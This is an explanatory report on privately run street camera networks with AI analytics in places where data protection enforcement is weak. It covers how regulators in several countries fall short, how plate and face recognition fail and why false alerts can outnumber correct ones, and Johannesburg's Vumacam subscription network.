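# Private surveillance networks with AI analytics in cities with weak data protection enforcement

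## Private camera networks and what weak enforcement means

A private surveillance network is a group of linked cameras that someone other than the state owns or runs and that covers public or shared space, such as streets, car parks or the roads inside a gated estate. Shops and banks have filmed their own premises for decades, mostly onto recorders that nobody checked unless something went wrong. In a network, the cameras feed one system, so a person with a login can follow a car from one suburb into the next. Software, usually called analytics, does much of the watching. It reads, matches, flags or searches video automatically, for example by turning a number plate into text, comparing a face with stored faces or picking out behaviour that is unusual for the location. A guard can follow only a few screens at a time and has to be paid every month. According to Research ICT Africa's *Re Ntse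 Re Go Lebile*, a study of automated surveillance in Botswana and South Africa, the incentive behind the technology is to reduce the human work of analysing large video streams.

The extent of these networks is often unknown. Basimanyane and Gandhi report in *Striking a balance between CCTV surveillance and the digital right to privacy* that private security companies dominate camera surveillance in South Africa's gated communities, and that little information exists on its national extent. This makes regulation difficult, because a regulator cannot inspect a network without knowing it exists.

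### Who owns the cameras, and who may search them

Private networks come about in four main ways. In Johannesburg, a company installs its own cameras along public streets and sells access by subscription. Flock Safety, an American company, does something similar with cameras that read number plates. In São Paulo, private owners connect their cameras to a city government system that includes facial recognition. In Hyderabad, in southern India, the law requires private owners to install cameras. Other networks have no paying subscribers or legal mandate. A charity in New Orleans runs cameras with facial recognition and works with the police, and criminal groups in Mexico put up their own cameras.

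How a camera network is set up determines whom a regulator could hold to account. A company that sells access has an address, contracts and a bank account, so a regulator can fine it effectively. Where private cameras feed a city system, the owner and the city can each blame the other when something goes wrong. An owner who installs a camera only because the law requires it may lack both the money and the interest to secure the recordings. A criminal group that runs cameras will ignore the regulator.

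To judge what a private camera network can do to the people it films, one has to know who pays for it, who holds the footage, who writes the watchlist and who may run searches, because ownership alone is a poor guide.

Whoever pays for the cameras usually has a large say in where they go. *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance* (Ramiro and Cruz, 2023) describes a scheme in the Brazilian city of Recife under which the supplier pays to install street "totems" with facial recognition, Wi-Fi and advertising screens, and in exchange may rent the screens to other businesses. Because the city gets the equipment free, it has less reason to ask how accurate the equipment is. The supplier has a reason to prefer busy corners, where more people will see the advertisements, over dangerous ones.

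Whoever holds the footage controls how long it is kept and how well it is protected, and the police go to them for copies. Footage spread across thousands of shop recorders is hard to search in bulk, though many of those recorders will be poorly secured. A single company archive is easier to secure, but it is also far more valuable to thieves and far more useful to anyone with permission to view it.

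A watchlist contains the plates or faces that trigger an alert when the software finds a match. Police may supply one, such as a list of stolen cars, but the technology doesn't stop a security firm or a residents' group from adding a plate because somebody thought the driver looked out of place. People on a watchlist seldom know it. If the entry is wrong or out of date, they find out when a patrol stops them. To have it removed, they need to know who added it.

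Searches can reach more people than alerts, because an alert concerns somebody already on the list, while a search can concern anyone who passed a camera within the operator's retention period. An officer looking for a stolen van and an officer looking for a former girlfriend type the same kind of query. A reviewer can tell the two apart afterwards only by reading the search log, which records who searched, when, for what and with what stated reason. Searching for a former girlfriend is an example of secondary use, meaning the use of footage or data for a purpose other than the one given at collection. Secondary use can also be official, as when one agency collects plates to find stolen cars and another searches them for its own purposes.

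### What data protection law asks of a camera operator

Data protection laws differ from country to country, but most put similar duties on anyone who handles information about identifiable people. Dube (2026), in *International Privacy Day 2026*, finds several of these duties in African instruments, including the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data. Four of these duties matter most for cameras.

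An operator needs a lawful basis, a reason for filming that the law recognises. Consent works badly on a street, where people can refuse only by walking somewhere else, so operators tend to rely on "legitimate interest", the argument that their need for security outweighs the intrusion on those they film. An operator who collects footage to catch burglars may not then use it for whatever they like, and must delete recordings once they have served their purpose. The duty to delete probably prevents more harm than people recognise, since nobody can steal or misuse a deleted recording. The operator must also keep the data secure, which in practice means passwords, encryption, software updates and control over who has an account.

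Many data protection laws exempt people who handle data for purely domestic reasons, but in Ireland the exemption does not cover a home camera that captures areas beyond the property line. *Case Studies CCTV*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that a householder whose camera captures people in the street or in a neighbour's garden must either change what it captures or take on the duties of any other operator. When one person complained about a neighbour's cameras, the Commission contacted the neighbour and obtained footage to check what the cameras covered. Ordinary enforcement like this needs an official with the time to make contact and a camera owner with a reason to reply.

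A data protection authority is the public body that supervises how others use personal data. Before any harm occurs, it may keep a register of organisations, or of the people responsible for data inside them. It may also call for an impact assessment, a written study of how a planned system could harm people and how the operator will reduce the risk. Later, it takes complaints, inspects operators, orders them to stop or change something, and fines those who refuse.

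South Africa's Information Regulator has most of these tools. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) lists the power to summon witnesses, search premises, seize material and issue enforcement notices. Acts Online's *Information Regulator Escalates Formal Enforcement Under POPIA and PAIA* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10 million rand. (POPIA is the Protection of Personal Information Act, the country's data protection statute; PAIA is its access-to-information law, which the Regulator also enforces.) But each tool depends on the one before it. Organisations must register the officer responsible for their data, and Malinga's *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Regulator's chief executive estimated that the roughly 40,000 officers registered were about 1% of those who should be. On that estimate, an inspector who started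 from the register would miss nearly all the organisations that should be on it.

The Regulator's orders can also fail in court. It ordered the education department to stop publishing school-leaving results in newspapers, the department appealed, and in January 2025 a court sided with the department. The Regulator has appealed that ruling. In its plan, it names budget constraints as a threat to its ability to bring or defend such cases.

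### How weak enforcement shows

Enforcement is weak where the law is missing, where it exempts the use in question, or where nobody applies it because the authority lacks powers, staff, money or independence. An outsider can look for five signs:

- The country has no general data protection law.
- The law exempts public security.
- The authority has not begun work, or the government has abolished it.
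- The authority has few inspectors for the number of organisations it supervises.
- The authority has issued no decisions against camera operators.

These signs are not equally good evidence. Anyone can check whether a statute exists. An exemption is harder to assess because it may cover the police but not a private company's own filming, so whether it applies may depend largely on whom the company is filming for. A lack of decisions is the hardest to interpret, since it could mean that operators behave well or that nobody complained. It is strong evidence only where something else shows that an operator broke the rules and the authority did not act.

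South Africa's problem is the Regulator's lack of capacity. According to Malinga, it had 92 staff in March 2025 and planned to hire more, but its chief executive complained that better-paying employers kept poaching the people it trained. Its budget for 2026/27 is 140.3 million rand, of which 22.4 million goes to the data protection programme. Salaries take 21.4 million of that, leaving under 1 million rand for the programme's other expenses that year, though the Regulator pays for its lawyers from another part of the budget. Its targets reflect these limits. It finished 66% of complex data protection complaints on time in 2024/25 and aims for 50% in 2026/27. It plans 50 inspections on its own initiative under the access-to-information law but gives no corresponding number for data protection.

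Data breach notifications to the regulator are rising. ITWeb reported 2,374 in the 2024/25 financial year, about 198 a month, and about 284 a month in the early part of the following year. With this workload, the regulator is unlikely to inspect a camera network that nobody has complained about.

The Regulator lists among its own weaknesses the lack of a clear policy position on legitimate interest, the sale of personal information and the use of CCTV. All three matter to a company that films streets and sells access to the footage. The Regulator is also not yet fully independent, because it is still separating from the justice department, of which it used to be a branch. Even so, it has drafted a code of conduct for gated communities, which Polity (2026), a South African news site, described in March. The code singles out CCTV as a key risk and covers security operators and technology suppliers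 as well as homeowners' associations, but as a draft it is not binding. In September Polity (2026) reported several open investigations and assessments, including one into the provincial e-government department in Gauteng, where Johannesburg lies. But when the Regulator wrote its plan for the year, it had yet to finalise the procedural rules for the committee that hears its data protection cases.

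Brazil's general data protection law excludes public security and criminal investigation and leaves them to a separate law. A commission of jurists drafted one in 2020, but when Ramiro and Cruz wrote in 2023, Brazil still had no such law and the national authority had issued no guidelines on the subject. They call the result a "grey zone", in which a private supplier works under the legitimacy of the public administration with little of its accountability. The exemption is not total, since by their reading data protection principles still apply and the law provides for impact reports to the authority. But an operator who wants to avoid questions can still argue that the cameras serve public security.

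India has a data protection law, but the board designated to enforce it has no members. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government is bringing it into force in stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect first, on 13 November 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Decrypting India’s Data Protection Regime*, 2025). The responsible ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). In *India's Data Protection Board*, Chaudhary (2026) noted in August that a growing number of court decisions were already referring litigants to the Board. Someone who goes to court over a camera could therefore be referred to a body that cannot yet hear the complaint.

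Filling the posts on India's Data Protection Board will not solve the enforcement problem. According to PAI's *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025), organisations have 18 months from November 2025 to comply, so the main duties take effect only in May 2027. DSCI's *FAQs on Data Protection Board* states that the central government appoints the Board's members, which is awkward because the Board may have to rule on the government's own use of data. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) addresses a separate problem, the state's exemptions.

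Mexico moved in the opposite direction from India when it abolished its independent data protection institute in 2025 and gave the work to a federal ministry. A law still governs private companies' use of data, but the official who now applies it answers to the president's cabinet.

| Country | General data protection law | Public security | Authority in 2026, with staff or budget where known |
|---|---|---|---|
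| South Africa | In force | Exempt in part, where other laws protect the data | Working; 92 staff (March 2025); 140.3 million rand for 2026/27 |
| Brazil | In force | Outside the general law | Working; no guidelines on public security as of 2023 |
| India | Passed in 2023; main duties from May 2027 | Broad exemptions for the state | No chairperson or members by mid-November; 100 million rupees budgeted for 2026/27, according to PAI |
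| Mexico | In force, rewritten in 2025 | Privacy rights can give way to it | Independent institute abolished; a ministry does its work |
| United States | None at federal level | No general law to be exempt from | No dedicated federal authority |

The United States has never passed a general federal privacy law, even though it is rich, its courts work, and its regulators can be fierce in other fields. Congress has legislated for particular sectors, such as medical records and credit reports, and the Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies rather than companies or city police. The closest thing to a national privacy authority is the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency that can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. That power is useful when a camera company lies to its customers. It is much less useful when a company is open about what it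 does, because no general federal statute sets how long the company may keep a license plate record or who may search it. Some states have filled part of the gap, including California, which has its own privacy agency, so an operator's duties vary by state.

Money, then, is a poor guide to whether anyone supervises a camera network. South Africa's Regulator, which has 92 staff, has the legal power to enter a camera company's control room, and no US federal privacy official does. But the United States has public records laws, civil suits, and reporters who know how to use both, so abuses there come to light more often than they would in a place where the search logs stay on a company's server. A longer list of known American cases is therefore weak evidence that American networks do more harm.

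## How cameras recognise plates, faces and behaviour, and how they err

Licence plate recognition is the simplest of the analytics in these networks, because governments design number plates to be legible. The software finds the plate in the image, separates the characters, identifies each one and puts them back in order. *PatrolVision* (2025), which describes a plate reader for police dashcams, divides the task in the same way. The system adds the time and the camera's location to the resulting text, compares the text with a watchlist and alerts somebody if it finds a match. It usually stores the record whether or not it finds one.

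Storage is the step that affects drivers who are not on any list. A single record showing that a car passed a camera at 07:42 is of little use. Two months of records can show the area where the car starts most mornings, the place where it stops for eight hours, and the one evening a week when it goes somewhere else. A private operator may have no access to the official register of vehicle owners, but someone who already knows the plate, such as a jealous husband, doesn't need it.

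### How plate readers go wrong

Plate readers perform remarkably well under controlled conditions, according to *LPLCv2* (2026), which presents a set of images for training software to judge whether a plate is legible. Reading plates on streets is harder. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) reports one system's results on 3,263 video frames. The system found the plate and named the right state in 80.9% of them, missed the plate in 8.3%, and marked the wrong spot or named the wrong state in 4.8%. The other frames contained no plate. Most misses happened because something blocked the view. Naming the wrong state can be serious, because two American states can issue the same characters to different cars.

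Accuracy figures from one country may not hold in another. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) reports that non-standard regional plate designs caused about 70% of the character-reading errors in a test of a roadside device for Indian roads. *DashCop* (2025), a system that tickets motorcyclists from dashcam video, read plates best when the motorcycle travelled in the same direction as the camera car. Adding a human check eliminated its false positives and raised its F1 score, a measure that combines false positives and misses, from 72% to 82%.

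Software can also try to sharpen a blurred plate by filling in detail that resembles the plates in its training data, so it may produce a clear picture of the wrong character. *LPLCv2* judges such methods not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use and notes that they can make good images worse.

A correctly read plate can still trigger a wrong alert. If the police return a stolen car to its owner but nobody removes the plate from the list of stolen cars, every camera the owner passes will report the car as stolen. A test of reading accuracy won't reveal this error, because the software read the plate correctly. Any service that sends plate alerts to guards or police carries this risk, including Proof 360 in Johannesburg and Flock Safety in the United States, where alerts have led to wrongful stops.

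### How a face becomes an alert

Facial recognition software begins by finding a face in the image and turning it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a vector, or template. Developers train the network to produce more similar vectors for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The software scores how similar the new vector is to each one on the watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold the system's owner has chosen, somebody receives an alert and compares the two photographs by eye.

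The threshold is necessary because two photographs of the same face never give identical vectors. For example, a wanted man on a dark street might score 0.71 against his police photograph, while a stranger who resembles him scores 0.74. A threshold of 0.70 would flag both men, 0.73 only the stranger, and 0.75 neither. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alerts but increases misses. A score of 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of a match. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers use different scales, so a threshold that suits one product can't be carried over to another.

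Whoever sets the alert threshold also decides who bears the system's errors. A security company that promises to catch burglars has a reason to set it low and accept more false alerts, because its subscribers will notice a missed burglar, while the strangers its guards stop by mistake are not its customers.

Retrospective searches often use no threshold. An investigator submits a picture, and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however poor the resemblance. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and the investigator has to rule them out using other evidence as well as the photographs.

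People are not very good at checking face matches. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST specialist Grother (2026) rates current algorithms far above humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the human is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. All of these may apply to a control room guard on a night shift. The comparison is also hard because the software has already picked the face on its list that looks most like the one on the street. Human review still has value, since a person may notice a scar that one photograph lacks, or find out that the suspect was in prison at the time. But it did not prevent the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, which Grother uses as examples, or stop police from wrongly detaining people after alerts in São Paulo.

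### Image quality and demographic differences

Face recognition in video has improved a great deal. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers on people who were mostly not posing for the camera, and compared the best of them with the best from 2015. It set thresholds to limit the number of false positives.

| Setting | People in the database | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
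|---|---|---|---|
| Airport-style concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| News video of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The celebrity videos were difficult because the faces often turned away from the camera and the reference photographs varied in quality. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, the software could recognise people at 300 metres, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. These results are for the best algorithms, and a cheap system on an old camera may use a much worse one.

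Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a normal photograph of a different person. NIST's leaderboard document says only that poor images in general may raise or lower false positives, depending on the algorithm. Old watchlist photographs also cause errors, especially for people who were young when photographed. Grother presents one test of a 2024 algorithm in which searches made ten years after the original photograph missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been young teenagers in it.

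Operators can fix the bad lighting that makes face recognition software miss people with dark skin, but better cameras will not remove demographic differences in false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these differences occur even when the photographs are good, which can happen when the training data contain too few faces from a group. NIST's leaderboard document reports results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. It wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women of 20 or younger about once in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

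Some published ratios need adjusting for the number of people from each group in the database. For another algorithm, NIST reports that searches for East Asian women gave false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. But the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, so each search for one had more chances to produce a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate is still roughly 60 times as high.

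NIST also gives a hypothetical example of how unevenly false matches can fall on men and women. A database holds 80,000 men and 20,000 women. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons, two different men once in 10 million, and never a man with a woman. An operator then searches for 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are not in the database. The searches produce about 200 false matches for women and eight for men, so women account for 96% of the errors although they make up only a fifth of the database.

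Some face recognition algorithms treat demographic groups much more evenly than others. NIST advises knowing which algorithm a system uses, testing it before deployment and setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. When a camera checks faces against a watchlist, nearly everyone who passes is not on the list, so false matches fall on innocent passers-by. This matters in São Paulo and New Orleans, which have large black populations and networks that match faces.

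### Why rare errors can outnumber correct alerts

A false match rate of one in a million may refer to comparisons between two faces rather than to people walking past. If so, and the watchlist holds 10,000 faces, the system compares each passer-by with all 10,000, and about one passer-by in 100 will set off a false alert. According to NIST, most search algorithms compare faces one pair at a time in this way, though a significant minority don't.

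Even a low rate of false alerts per passer-by can mislead, because most alerts may still be wrong when few passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 20 of them are on the list. If the software finds 80% of the 20, it produces 16 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other 999,980, it produces about 100 false ones. Only 16 of the 116 alerts, or about 14%, are correct, so a guard who trusts every alert will be wrong about six times out of seven, even though the software correctly clears about 99.99% of the people who are not on the list. The table changes one input at a time.

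| Case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as above | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Software finds 95% of listed people | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 2 listed people in the crowd | about 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 200 listed people in the crowd | 160 | 100 | 62% |
| False alert for 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 1,000 | 2% |
| False alert for 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| False alert for 3 in a million | 16 | 3 | 84% |

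The result depends mainly on how often the software flags strangers and how many wanted people are in the crowd. Finding a larger share of the wanted people barely changes it.

British police have published figures that look much better than the example. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or ten false alerts from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Over the same year, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest followed a correct alert, about 99% or more of alerts were correct. Figures for the calendar year 2025 are similar. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from over 3.5 million faces, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial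 review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts.

London's low false alert rate explains part of the gap. Its police also found far more wanted people, making about 320 arrests per million faces, compared with 16 correct alerts in the example. Camera placement probably helped. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, a south London district that police chose partly for its high crime rate, they scanned some 470,000 people and made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert for the pilot. In Essex, police made only 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans over two years, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

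A facial recognition system can have a very low error rate and still help to catch nobody if almost nobody on its watchlist walks past, as a trial at London railway stations shows. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the count had passed 500,000 faces, still with only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The trial had cost £320,000, or about 64 pence per face.

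Sussex Police counted 61 alerts from 180,000 faces and called every one correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But a system with a true rate of one false alert per 60,000 faces would have about a 5% chance of producing none in a sample that size. When Statewatch wrote about Croydon, the police had not released the full evaluation. None of these police figures measures how many wanted people the software missed, because nobody knows who they were. Police could estimate that by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

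Eight of the ten false alerts in London's annual report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The probability of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If half were black and the software treated everyone alike, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time. If a fifth were black, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias or to rule one out.

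### Behaviour, clothing and search in ordinary words

Anomaly detection works without a watchlist. *Artificial intelligence turns security cameras into active monitoring systems* (Andrion, 2026) describes Agatha, a product of the São Paulo company Noleak. The software observes a scene to learn what is normal there, such as where cars park and when people come and go, then sends departures from that pattern to a human. iSentry, which Johannesburg's private street network uses, is the same type of product.

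Behaviour analytics can be very useful. An electricity distributor in Minas Gerais was losing equipment to thieves and had to go through weeks of footage after each theft. Agatha narrowed one such search to the ten minutes that showed the intruder, a contractor in a restricted area. But unusual behaviour is a poor indicator of crime. In housing complexes and monitored neighbourhoods, Agatha also sends alerts when an unfamiliar vehicle lingers, and the driver could be a burglar's lookout or equally a courier or a carer waiting for a client. Error rates are hard to define for these alerts because, while a plate reading is simply right or wrong, an alert can correctly identify an unfamiliar car and still send a guard to question someone who has done nothing wrong.

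Operators can add recognition functions to cameras already on the street, and residents cannot tell by looking at a camera which functions are running. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that British councils were buying cameras whose makers advertise facial recognition and the detection of weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and that users choose which functions to switch on. Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193, both without first consulting the public.

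Other software follows people without using their faces. It converts a person's whole figure, including clothing, build and bags, into a vector, much as facial recognition does with a face, and looks for similar figures on other cameras. It can also match vehicles by make, model and colour, which helps when mud covers the plate. *FOI003398 FOI Control Room* (2026), a freedom of information request to the Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead, asks about clothing and vehicle searches, among other functions, and names BriefCam and Fusus as examples of search tools. The method loses people who change jackets and confuses people in the same uniform, so it is better suited to following someone across town for an afternoon than to finding them again a month later.

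Operators can also search in ordinary words instead of choosing from a menu of colours and vehicle types. Developers train a model on images paired with descriptions until it produces similar vectors for a picture and a matching phrase. The system converts each stored frame into a vector once. When a guard types "man carrying a ladder near a white van", it converts the phrase too and ranks the frames by similarity. A larger model that handles both images and text can then answer questions about the best-matching clips.

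Like a face search without a threshold, such a search returns the closest frames even if no man with a ladder ever passed. It can also easily get small objects wrong, as well as phrases that depend on who did what to whom. Unless the vendor blocks the query, a guard can type "suspicious person" and get results. The ranking will then reflect the kinds of people the training data paired with such words, even though nobody wrote a rule about who looks suspicious.

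Buyers have less independent evidence about these functions than about facial recognition. Hom and colleagues left clothing, anomaly detection and the matching of people across cameras by appearance out of NIST's video test. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) tested searches of written records in *Kierston & KierstonBench*. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, along with the plate, phone, bank and government records that their daily lives would produce. They gave 16 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, up to 20 minutes per question. The questions included where a person lived, where a car's trip began and ended, and what the true plate was when several readings conflicted.

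Most of the models could not do the tasks and named people without enough evidence in the records. A few of the strongest solved most of the tasks and named no one when the evidence was too weak, but they were sometimes fooled by common deceptions, and none could replace an investigator. The test used no video and no real people, so it cannot give an error rate for a camera network. It shows that the best models can already reconstruct much of a person's movements from scattered records. Weaker models may be more dangerous in a private network, because they are likely to be cheaper and they named people when they should have named no one.

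### What happens when watching becomes cheap

Noleak's founder, Rafael Libardi, told Andrion that one operator can effectively monitor only a few dozen cameras, but 1,000 to 2,000 with automatic screening. His figures should be treated with some caution because he sells the product, but even a much smaller gain would substantially cut staffing costs. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs. At 30 cameras per operator, a network of 1,000 cameras therefore needs about 140 employees, compared with four or five if Libardi's figures for automatic screening are right.

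The computing also uses little electricity. The roadside device in the Indian test drew 9.6 watts while processing 29 frames a second, so in a full day it would use less electricity than a typical household refrigerator.

Human checks may suffer if operators have too much video to review. Libardi says the software discards more than 99.8% of irrelevant images. With 1,000 cameras, the remaining 0.2% could still amount to two hours of irrelevant video for every hour an operator works. To keep up, the operator would have to rely on stills and quick glances. Grother finds that time pressure is one of the conditions under which people are worst at comparing faces.

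When guards had to watch the footage themselves, most of it went unseen, which protected people nobody had a particular reason to look for. Software can check every camera all day and search months of recordings for a plate, a face or a red jacket.

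## Johannesburg: a private street camera network sold by subscription

Vumacam, a private company, films Johannesburg's streets from poles on public pavements and rents the video to security firms. The city government installed its first cameras in 2009 and had 574 in 2022, though the press reported that some were broken. Vumacam had more than 5,000 in the city by then, three years after its launch, according to the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa’s Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022).

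The company had many potential customers. In 2022, South Africa had 11,372 registered security companies, which employed 564,540 guards, about three times the staff of the national police. The Pulitzer Center traces this to the late 1970s, when the apartheid government used the police to control unrest and left much ordinary police work to private firms. Guards work for paying clients and lack the legal powers of police officers, but many patrol with guns.

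### From fibre cables to camera poles

The network grew out of a neighbourhood patrol business. According to Kwet's *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa*, Ricky Croock, now Vumacam's chief executive, ran a firm called CSS Tactical that sent armed guards around Johannesburg's wealthier suburbs. Around 2008 the firm began using iSentry, anomaly detection software originally made for the Australian military. The Croock family's investment company, Imfezeko, has iSentry's developer in its portfolio.

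By 2010 CSS Tactical had 44 cameras in the small suburb of Dunkeld. Software needs sharp video, which requires a fast connection, so Croock began laying fibre-optic cable there around 2011 and soon sold home internet over it as a second source of income. A rival, Vumatel, started laying fibre in 2014 in Parkhurst, a mostly white suburb of about 5,000 people. The head of the Parkhurst residents' association told Dutch television that the project came from a need for security, though most customers thought of it as faster internet. Vumatel bought Croock's fibre company in 2016, and shortly afterwards Vumatel and Imfezeko set up Vumacam as a joint venture.

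In early 2019, TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported that Vumacam was behind the unexplained poles Johannesburg residents had seen going up, and that it planned to install 15,000 cameras, most of them within a year. Daily Maverick listed Melville, Norwood, Greenside, Linden, Emmarentia and Bryanston among the areas that would get cameras, and put the cost at 500 million rand.

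The price in 2019 was 730 rand per camera per month, then about $50. Craighall and Craighall Park, two suburbs that share a residents' association, had 159 cameras by 2022, 70 of which read number plates. A security firm that rented all 159 at the 2019 price would have paid about 116,000 rand a month.

At that price, Vumacam does best if it can rent each camera to several subscribers. The reported budget comes to about 33,000 rand per camera. Ignoring running costs, one subscriber's fees would take almost four years to cover that, while five subscribers' fees would take about nine months. Each additional subscriber also means another control room that can watch people on the street. Vumacam had 50 security companies as subscribers by March 2021. A year later, it declined to tell the Pulitzer Center how many customers it had or what it charged.

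TechCentral's *Vumacam announces big Jo'burg expansion drive* (2022) describes a 60-million-rand plan to add cameras in the city. ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026) gives the most recent camera count, from the government of Gauteng, Johannesburg's province.

| Date | Cameras | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Room for 3,000 | More than 900 poles already standing | TechCentral |
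| Later in 2019 | 2,000 | Active cameras | Kwet |
| April 2022 | Over 6,600 | Whole network; more than 5,000 in Johannesburg | Pulitzer Center |
| June 2022 | 1,850 more | Planned additions in Johannesburg | TechCentral |
| 2025/26 | 7,271 | Vumacam cameras the province could use | ITWeb |

The last figure may leave out cameras that Vumacam doesn't share with the province, so the whole network could be larger. Still, the figure is less than half of the 15,000 cameras the company had said it would install in Johannesburg alone.

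Wealth determined where the first cameras went. When the Pulitzer Center's reporters visited Soweto, a large and predominantly black township, in 2022, they found Vumatel's fibre but none of Vumacam's cameras. In richer areas, the camera poles stood too close together to count from a moving car. Residents there had some say, and a Vumatel manager told Kwet that a few suburbs had turned Vumacam down over privacy. But a resident of Emmarentia, another suburb, complained that only about 50 people had come to the meeting about the cameras there, and that nobody had consulted the many non-residents who drive through. A gardener who lives in Soweto and works in Emmarentia would be filmed every working day without having had a vote on the cameras.

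In 2022 Croock said that Vumacam would soon charge subscribers a flat fee for access to all its feeds in the country. He compared it to a mobile phone contract, where customers pay for coverage and don't choose the towers. The change would let Vumacam put cameras in places with no paying customers nearby, and would let a firm hired to protect three streets view the feeds from all the others.

### What happens after an alert

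Subscribers watch the cameras through Vumacam's platform, Proof 360. The Pulitzer Center's reporters saw it in use in the control room of AI Surveillance, a security company. Croock founded the company with Rob Nichols but later left to avoid a conflict with Vumacam's other customers. Large screens covered the control room's walls, mainly for show. Staff monitored the cameras from two rows of computers below, where Proof 360 displayed only the footage that had triggered an alert.

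iSentry generates anomaly alerts after learning what is normal for a camera, which takes about 100 hours of its footage. Staff can also add fixed rules, such as a line nobody should cross or an area where cars should never stop. When something breaks a rule or departs from the usual pattern, an operator in the first row sees the clip and can dismiss it, comment on it or escalate it. Escalated clips go to dispatchers in the second row, who follow the client's instructions. They may text a guard on the site to move someone along, or call the police.

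One hundred hours is just over four days, too short to cover both a weekend and an ordinary week, let alone a school holiday. According to Kwet, operators' decisions continue to train the system after the first 100 hours. This should reduce alerts for harmless events that operators repeatedly dismiss. But if operators tend to escalate clips of a certain kind of person, the software can learn to flag similar clips more often.

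Plate alerts need no learning period. The system compares each plate with a police database of vehicles linked to crime, and the alert includes whatever the police have written about the car. Nichols read reporters an alert that linked a car to several home invasions and murders and warned that the people in it used high-calibre weapons and would not hesitate to shoot. Guards need that warning if the suspects are in the car, but if the entry is out of date, or a thief has copied the plate from someone else's car, it sends armed guards who expect to be shot at towards an innocent driver. Vumacam knew about the copying, and in 2022 it was building a function to detect identical plates in two places at once.

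A recent case in Alexandra, a poor township beside some of the city's richest suburbs, shows the service Vumacam's customers pay for. *Vumacam helps recover hijacked vehicle in Alexandra* (Davison, 2026) gives largely the company's version. A witness stuck in traffic raised the first alarm by filming the hijacking on a phone, and the video spread. Once the car was known to be stolen, Vumacam's system, by then called Vumacam Proof, helped work out which way it was heading, and officers from a tactical unit intercepted it. Four suspects fled on foot, one allegedly dropping an unlicensed gun, and the victim was unharmed.

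Vumacam stores footage for up to 30 days, during which police officers and lawyers can request a permanent copy as evidence. In 2019 the company told Kwet that the police needed a subpoena to get any data from it. But officers can use the cameras at a subscriber's premises without asking Vumacam. Nichols said that police had been in AI Surveillance's control room the week before the reporters' visit, and that one officer had spent a whole day there using the cameras. The Pulitzer Center found that police sometimes went through private firms in this way to avoid opening an official enquiry.

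### The shared watchlist and the private ones

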